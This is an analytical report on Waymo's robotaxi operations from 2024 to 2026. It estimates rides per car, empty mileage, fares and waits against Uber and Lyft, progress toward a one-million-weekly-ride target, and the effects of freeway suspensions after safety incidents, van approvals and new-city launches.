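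The table shows the miles of each kind per trip, calculated from Platform Aeronaut's monthly figures, to identify where the improvement came from.

| Month | Miles waiting or repositioning, per trip | Miles to the pickup, per trip | Miles with a passenger, per trip | Empty share of all miles | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.77 | 1.07 | 2.68 | 51.5% | 38 |
| May 2024 | 2.56 | 0.95 | 2.78 | 55.7% | 38 |
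| January 2025 | 2.60 | 0.76 | 2.97 | 53.0% | 30 |
| September 2025 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 3.60 | 44.3% | 18 |
| March 2026 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 3.90 | 41.6% | 18 |

Empty miles per trip were 2.85 in January 2024 and 2.86 in September 2025. The share of miles driven empty fell over those twenty months because passengers travelled further per trip. By December 2023, Waymo had already made most of the improvement that Abdelhalim measured, with empty miles per trip down to 2.9.

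Waymo's improvement looks larger when measured from May 2024. It had just begun charging in Los Angeles, and its cars were driving 3.5 empty miles for every trip. By March 2026 that had fallen by about a fifth, to 2.8, while the average trip had become 40% longer. The share of miles driven empty fell by 14 percentage points, about 6 from fewer empty miles per trip and 8 from longer trips.

The average wait halved in the same period. Because empty miles fell far less, much of the time saved must have been time the cars had spent standing still.

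The size of the empty share has disappointed people who hoped robotaxis would reduce traffic. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40% for Uber and Lyft, so Waymo is no better on this measure. David Zipper, a transportation writer, told Streetsblog California (2026) that people in the industry had assured him deadheading would become very low, but that "it's pretty clear that's not happening."

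The empty share is a poor guide to the number of rides per car, though, because it also falls when passengers take longer trips, which leave each car time for fewer rides. If trips in other states lengthened as California's did, the average Waymo carried passengers about 31 miles a day in May 2024 and 76 in March 2026, a 2.4-fold increase, while rides per car rose 1.7-fold.

### What limits a car's rides

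Each Waymo car averages 19.4 paid rides a day, or one every 74 minutes. A ride takes about 16 minutes, going by the national average for 2025. If the 18-minute wait in California is typical and includes the drive to the next passenger, the ride and the wait together take 34 minutes, so a car is in service for about 11 hours a day. If the wait doesn't include the drive to the pickup, which is about a mile, the total is closer to 13 hours.

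During the rest of the day, the average car is charging, being cleaned or repaired, running tests, or parked because few people want a ride. Waymo doesn't publish how many hours go to each.

Each Waymo car averaged just under 150 miles a day in the first half of 2026, which makes charging unavoidable. That average is based on the increase in Waymo's total rider-only miles from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, after subtracting the miles driven in Atlanta before 2026, which only the later total includes. Driving empty to reposition uses charge as well as time.

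Waymo can do some of this charging at night, when demand is low. A fleet large enough for the evening peak has more cars than it needs at four in the morning, and running them all around the clock would add more empty miles than rides. In August 2024, neighbors of one of Waymo's Bay Area parking lots complained that the cars honked at each other overnight, according to Mathews.

A robotaxi can work longer than most drivers do. Slashdot's *Uber Says Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Outperforming 99% of Human Drivers in Austin* (2025) reports Uber's statement that its roughly 100 Waymos in Austin completed more trips per day than over 99% of the city's human drivers. Uber did not say how many trips they completed. Many of the drivers presumably worked only a few hours, so the comparison may reflect their short shifts more than how efficiently Waymo uses its cars.

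Waits are the part of the cycle with the most room for improvement. If Waymo halved them to 9 minutes and kept each car in service for the same 11 hours, the average would rise from 19 to about 26 rides a day. Adding four hours of service a day would have about the same effect if the extra hours were as busy as the current ones. Shortening each trip by a minute would add less than one ride a day.

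But when most cars are busy, the nearest free one is likely to be further away, which makes pickups slower. California's figures show such a trade-off. In January 2025, cars drove 2.6 miles per trip while waiting or repositioning and 0.76 miles to the pickup. By March 2026, they drove 1.8 miles while waiting or repositioning, but nearly a mile to the pickup. Waymo's expansion into the suburbs probably also lengthened the drive to pickups.

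A denser service can ease this trade-off, because with more cars and riders in the same area, the next request tends to come sooner and from closer by. Abdelhalim credits the growing fleet and ridership for the decline in pickup miles as a share of all miles. But there was no lasting reduction in the average distance to a pickup, which was 0.95 miles in May 2024 and 0.99 miles in March 2026. Waymo kept adding cars, but meanwhile it also kept expanding its service area.

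## Whether cars or riders set the limit, and why rides slowed after March 2026

Waymo was probably short of cars rather than riders while its weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 to 500,000. It charged more than Uber and Lyft and kept passengers waiting longer, but still found riders for the cars it added. Growth slowed after March 2026, though by less than it appears from the announced figures. The fleet was also growing more slowly, and rides in California were weak in July and August, which no single cause explains.

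### Telling the two shortages apart

If Waymo is short of cars, each new car should be about as busy as the old ones. If it is short of riders, adding cars spreads the same passengers over a larger fleet, so rides per car fall. From October 2024 to March 2026, the fleet roughly tripled while rides per car rose 7%, which fits a shortage of cars.

This test isn't decisive, because Waymo can use spare cars to create demand by lowering fares or opening new neighborhoods. Rides per car might then hold steady even if Waymo could find no more customers in the original neighborhoods. Fares and passengers' waiting times are therefore useful additional evidence.

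### Fares and waits compared with Uber and Lyft

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, studied nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. It compared prices and waiting times for Waymo, Tesla, Uber and Lyft, and separately surveyed 2,002 consumers in states with autonomous rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

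Waymo rides cost between 12% and 27% more than Uber and Lyft rides. The gap had been wider in Obi's earlier analysis, and TaxiPoint attributes the change to lower Waymo fares and higher Uber and Lyft fares. TechCrunch reported that passengers waited an average of 5.74 minutes for a Waymo, compared with 5.14 for a Lyft and 3.15 for an Uber. Waymo's average wait had been 4.28 minutes in April 2025.

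A company with too few riders probably wouldn't charge more than its competitors for a slower pickup. People may pay the premium because they like riding without a driver, but that doesn't explain the longer wait as well. The wait rose by 34% in about eight months, while the average drive to a pickup in California rose by 5%, from 0.79 miles in April 2025 to 0.83 in December. Riders may have been waiting for a car to finish its previous trip.

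The lower fares complicate this interpretation, because Waymo may have cut prices to fill its growing fleet. Obi's sample also covers the holidays and a December power outage in San Francisco, so the waits may have been unusually long.

Waymo's cars in California waited about 19 minutes between trips that December, while passengers waited almost six minutes for a car. Both can happen in one fleet because it may have spare cars before dawn and too few on a Friday evening.

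### Requests that went unfilled

Waymo filled between 95.0% and 95.9% of ride requests in California in each quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. In the fourth quarter it received about 3.9 million requests and filled 95.5% of them. Filling the rest would have added roughly 13,000 rides a week, an increase of less than 5%.

Waymo could still be short of cars despite the 95% rate, because riders see the fare before requesting one. Someone put off by a high price may open Uber instead and never appear among the unfilled requests. Waymo's fares depend partly on how many cars are available, so prices can keep requests close to what the fleet can handle. The 95% rate therefore gives little indication of how many people would have taken a Waymo at a lower price.

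Waymo's quarterly trips in California doubled between the first and fourth quarters of 2025, while the share of requests it filled changed by less than one percentage point. So demand at Waymo's fares grew about as fast as its capacity to serve it.

### Market share and the drivers of Los Angeles

Waymo's share of ride-hailing in California was still small in March 2026. If Uber and Lyft provided 26 million trips a month in the state, the middle of the range given earlier, Waymo's 1.36 million were about 5% of the three companies' total, up from about half a percent in May 2024. Most of the market was therefore still available to Waymo, although many Uber and Lyft trips took place outside its service areas.

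Its share was certainly higher in San Francisco, but Waymo withholds the local trip counts needed to calculate it. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates about 250,000 weekly rides in San Francisco and 90,000 in Los Angeles. The total is close to the state's count for spring 2026, but the split looks doubtful. Waymo's published rider-only miles rose by 15.3 million in each of the two areas between April and June. Sacra's split would therefore mean that each ride took about 13 miles of driving in Los Angeles and fewer than 5 in the Bay Area, including empty miles. Los Angeles is spread out, but the gap is probably not that wide.

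Gridwise, whose app helps gig drivers track their earnings, found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). This is indirect evidence about where Waymo's passengers came from.

One would expect this if some Waymo riders had switched from Uber and Lyft. But comparing earnings before and after Waymo's arrival cannot separate Waymo's effect from that of other changes in Los Angeles, such as changes in the number of people driving. Waymo's small statewide share also limits its likely effect. Even if every Waymo ride in March 2026 had replaced a trip with a human driver, drivers across California would have lost about one trip in twenty. The loss could have been much larger in the parts of Los Angeles that Waymo serves.

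### The target of one million rides

In May 2026 Waymo was still aiming for one million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to the Miami Herald. On 4 November, Sacra put the count at "more than 500,000", the level Waymo had announced in March.

The target required weekly rides to double in 280 days, when the previous doubling had taken 336. Waymo would have had to add about 12,500 rides to its weekly total each week, more than twice the 5,200 it had added in the year before March. At the old pace, Waymo would have reached about 666,000 weekly rides by 4 November and a little over 700,000 by the end of December.

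Waymo didn't have enough cars for its target of a million rides a week. At March's average of 19.4 rides per car per day, it would have needed about 7,400 cars, which is consistent with the 8,000 it reportedly planned to have by the end of 2026. But it was likely to have only 4,600 by then. At the same average, those cars would provide about 625,000 rides a week, 375,000 short of the target. Reaching a million would take 31 rides per car per day.

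Waymo's fleet grew 22%, from about 3,700 cars in late March to 4,488 in mid-November, so the missing cars don't explain why the announced figure stayed at 500,000 weekly paid rides.

### California's rides from April to September

California's exact counts peaked in April, fell in the summer and reached a record in September. The table extends the earlier ones with Platform Aeronaut's monthly totals and the third-quarter results in Hubbard's analysis.

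| Period in 2026 | Trips per week | Miles waiting or repositioning, per trip | Miles to the pickup, per trip | Miles with a passenger, per trip | Empty share of all miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 307,800 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 3.90 | 41.6% |
| April | 330,400 | 1.74 | 0.97 | 3.94 | 40.7% |
| May | 328,500 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 40.7% |
| June | 314,700 | 1.77 | 1.03 | 3.89 | 41.9% |
| July to September | 310,000 | 2.72 | 1.19 | 4.25 | 47.9% |

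The last row combines two different periods. Hubbard calculates that Waymo averaged about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, 13% below April. In September it gave 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week, 8% above the April peak.

The spring figures suggest that Waymo wasn't running out of riders. The average wait between trips fell from 18 minutes in March to under 17 in April and 16 in May, while weekly rides rose. California's stall earlier in the year may therefore have had more to do with where Waymo sent its new cars than with a lack of riders. Business Insider's *Waymo’s Bumpy Month* (2026) linked the state's slower growth to Waymo deploying resources in other regions.

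In the third quarter, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second quarter, but gave 3% fewer rides. About 85% of the extra miles were empty. The cars needed remote help about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter, so the extra miles also created more work for people.

But the fall in rides makes Waymo's business look weaker than it was. Trips became longer, so the total distance it carried passengers rose by almost 5% between the two quarters.

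### How busy were the cars outside California?

In September, Waymo's cars in California averaged about 24 rides a day each, based on 357,000 weekly rides and roughly 2,100 cars in the state, according to the Bloomberg breakdown that Herger reproduced. If the state actually had 2,400 cars, the average was about 21.

The average for the rest of the country is much less certain, because it depends on a national total that Waymo reported only as a minimum. The table shows this average for three possible totals and two estimates of the cars outside California. The smaller estimate assumes a national fleet of 4,000, and the larger assumes about 4,300, a mid-September figure interpolated between recall counts.

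| National rides per week | Rides outside California | Rides per car per day, with 1,900 cars | Rides per car per day, with 2,200 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 143,000 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| 550,000 | 193,000 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| 600,000 | 243,000 | 18.3 | 15.8 |

The first row is probably wrong, because it would mean that weekly rides outside California fell by a quarter from March's 192,200 even though Waymo was adding cars and cities there. Combined rider-only miles in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta did not fall between the first and second quarters. If rides outside California stayed level, the national total in September was about 550,000.

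Even at a total of 550,000 weekly rides, growth would have slowed from 5,200 additional rides each week before March to only about 2,000 since. Slower fleet growth could account for much of that drop. The fleet grew by about 23 cars a week after April, and at March's average rides per car, those cars would have added 3,100 rides to the weekly total each week. Fewer rides per car would account for the remaining gap of about 1,100.

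Even that gap might not exist. California's rides and the national fleet both grew 16% between March and September. If rides elsewhere had grown at the same rate, the total would have been about 580,000, which is still "more than 500,000".

### Freeway closures

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At first it offered these rides to customers who had selected a freeway preference in the app, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The service ran for about six months before Waymo first suspended it nationwide.

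In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April 2026, according to NHTSA's recall report. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day. A company spokesperson told Fox Business that service on ordinary streets continued (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).

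Sources disagree about when Waymo returned to the freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume operations on 25 June, while Hubbard dates the return to the end of July and says access came back gradually. Both could be right if Waymo first used only a few cars or routes, or drove without public passengers.

If the closure was an important cause of the slowdown, rides should have fallen after 19 May and recovered as the freeways reopened. Trips should also have become shorter. Each car would have had time for fewer rides because journeys on ordinary streets are slower, even if demand had stayed the same.

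June partly fits this prediction. Weekly rides in California were 4% lower than in May, and the average trip was 2% shorter. But trips were still longer than the October 2025 average of 3.64 miles, before Waymo offered freeway rides, so freeways can't be the main reason trips had lengthened.

The drop in July and August is harder to explain. Waymo averaged 288,000 rides a week over those two months, down from 315,000 in June, when the freeways were already closed to most or all riders. If July matched June, August averaged only about 261,000, even though the freeways were reopening. If August matched June, July averaged about 261,000, even though the freeways were no more closed than in June. In either case, something else reduced the number of rides, unless riders reacted to the closure several weeks late.

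Opening the freeways hadn't noticeably increased rides either, since California's rides barely grew that winter. Freeways seem to affect the length of trips more than their number.

Waymo stopped offering freeway rides again in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After the DMV banned Waymo from California freeways on 11 November, the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas that offered them, including Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A spokesperson said Waymo had restricted rides in the other markets to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California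 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The DMV will keep the restriction in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work, KQED reports. This second halt came too late to affect the 4 November figure. If it reduces rides as much as June's closure did, Waymo will lose about 4% of its California rides, or roughly 14,000 a week. Waymo's fourth-quarter report, due at the CPUC on 1 February 2027, should show whether rides fell by that much.

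The halt also undermines a forecast from August that assumed the freeways were open. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) projected more than 2 million paid trips a month in the state by early 2027, or about 450,000 a week.

### Free rides in the Ojai

From June until mid-August 2026, Waymo could not charge for Ojai rides in California because the vans could operate there only under the CPUC's fare-free pilot program. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ended this restriction on 14 August. Five days later, the vans were available to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

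The CPUC was responsible for only part of the delay. The DMV had approved the van and the larger California driving area on 21 November 2025, but Waymo waited 68 days to ask the CPUC for approval. In May it also had to provide more information on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions.

Free Ojai rides could make the paid count fall even if the number of passengers did not. The published count leaves out pilot rides, so a ride in an Ojai instead of a Jaguar would not be counted. After 14 August, those rides could move into the paid program. The paid count did dip in July and August and jump in September, which fits this explanation.

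The timing fits, but there were probably too few vans to explain the increase. Weekly rides rose by 69,000 from July and August to September. At 24 rides per car per day, Waymo would have needed about 410 Ojais in California to provide these rides. If it added Ojais steadily between April and November, it had about 280 nationwide in mid-July, some of them in Phoenix. If 200 were in California and all worked at the normal rate, free rides would account for at most half of the September increase. Waymo did not offer the vans to all riders until 19 August, so the true share was probably much smaller.

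The filings also suggest a small effect in June. Waymo's pilot report for the second quarter had about 46,000 more rows than the one for the first. If the pilot report, like the paid report, has 2.35 rows per completed trip, the additional rows represent about 19,500 trips. Even if all of them took place in June, they would add only 4,500 a week, a third of that month's fall in paid rides.

The wait for the CPUC's approval therefore probably cost Waymo more in delayed expansion than in uncounted rides.

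### Newly opened cities

Waymo added Nashville in April 2026 and invited its first riders in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September. Road to Autonomy reports that Houston, which had carried riders since February, opened to the general public in August. By mid-November, published counts of Waymo's areas ranged from 13 (Aguilar Prieto) to 15 (Potter and Paoletto).

New markets can lower the national average of rides per car even if established markets don't change, because Waymo sends cars to new markets well before it has many paying customers there. If this is the cause, rides per car should fall outside California but change little within it, except around San Diego and Sacramento.

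The available figures fit that prediction. Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta had at least 1,000 cars between them in September. If each gave 19.4 rides a day, together they provided about 136,000 a week. With a national total of 550,000, that leaves 57,000 weekly rides for the other 900 to 1,200 cars outside California, or about seven to nine per car per day. This would be less than half the average in the established markets, though some of the remaining cars were probably not yet carrying passengers.

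Temporary closures also reduced service in some newer cities. Waymo paused operations in several Southern states in spring 2026 while it improved its software, according to the Miami Herald. Harry Campbell of The Driverless Digest told Business Insider that he was surprised by how many problems Waymo was having with flooding and construction zones at this stage of the expansion.

Waymo was still expanding its service area in late October, adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The expansion gives more people access, but until they start using the service, the same cars have a larger area to cover.

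### Did the fleet outgrow demand?

The increase in empty driving is the best evidence that Waymo had more cars than it needed in California that summer. Miles driven while waiting or repositioning rose by 50% in a single quarter. Abdelhalim had found no particular trend in these miles through the end of 2025. They stayed near 1.75 per trip from April to June, then reached 2.72 in the third quarter.

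Hubbard suggests three possible reasons: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been positioning cars for its expansion, or the partial reopening of the freeways may have left cars badly distributed. The distance cars drive to pickups helps distinguish between them. The average rose by about a fifth, from 0.99 miles in the second quarter to 1.19 in the third. Extra cars in the same neighborhoods should have shortened that drive, because the nearest free car would be closer to the next passenger.

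That result fits expansion or poor distribution better than a simple surplus of cars. After the August approval, the area in Waymo's California report grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Waymo said it would open the new tracts gradually, so most of them probably had little or no service by the end of September, though cars may already have been driving there.

Demand may still have been weak in July and August. Residents go on vacation and universities are out of session, although summer visitors also need rides. Earlier years are little help in checking for a summer dip, because Waymo was growing very quickly in the summer of 2024 and recovering from the protests in the summer of 2025. Competition is a less likely cause. Tesla charged less than half the rival services' average price in Obi's study, but it had only 156 cars in the Bay Area, each with an employee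 in the driver's seat.

A lasting shortage of riders is hard to reconcile with September's ride numbers. September was Waymo's busiest month in California, with weekly rides up 24% from the July and August average, a much faster increase than in the number of cars. Some of those rides may have been Ojai trips that had previously gone uncounted, and some may have come from the reopened freeways. But even if free Ojai rides made up half of the increase, California would still have gained about 35,000 weekly rides within weeks.
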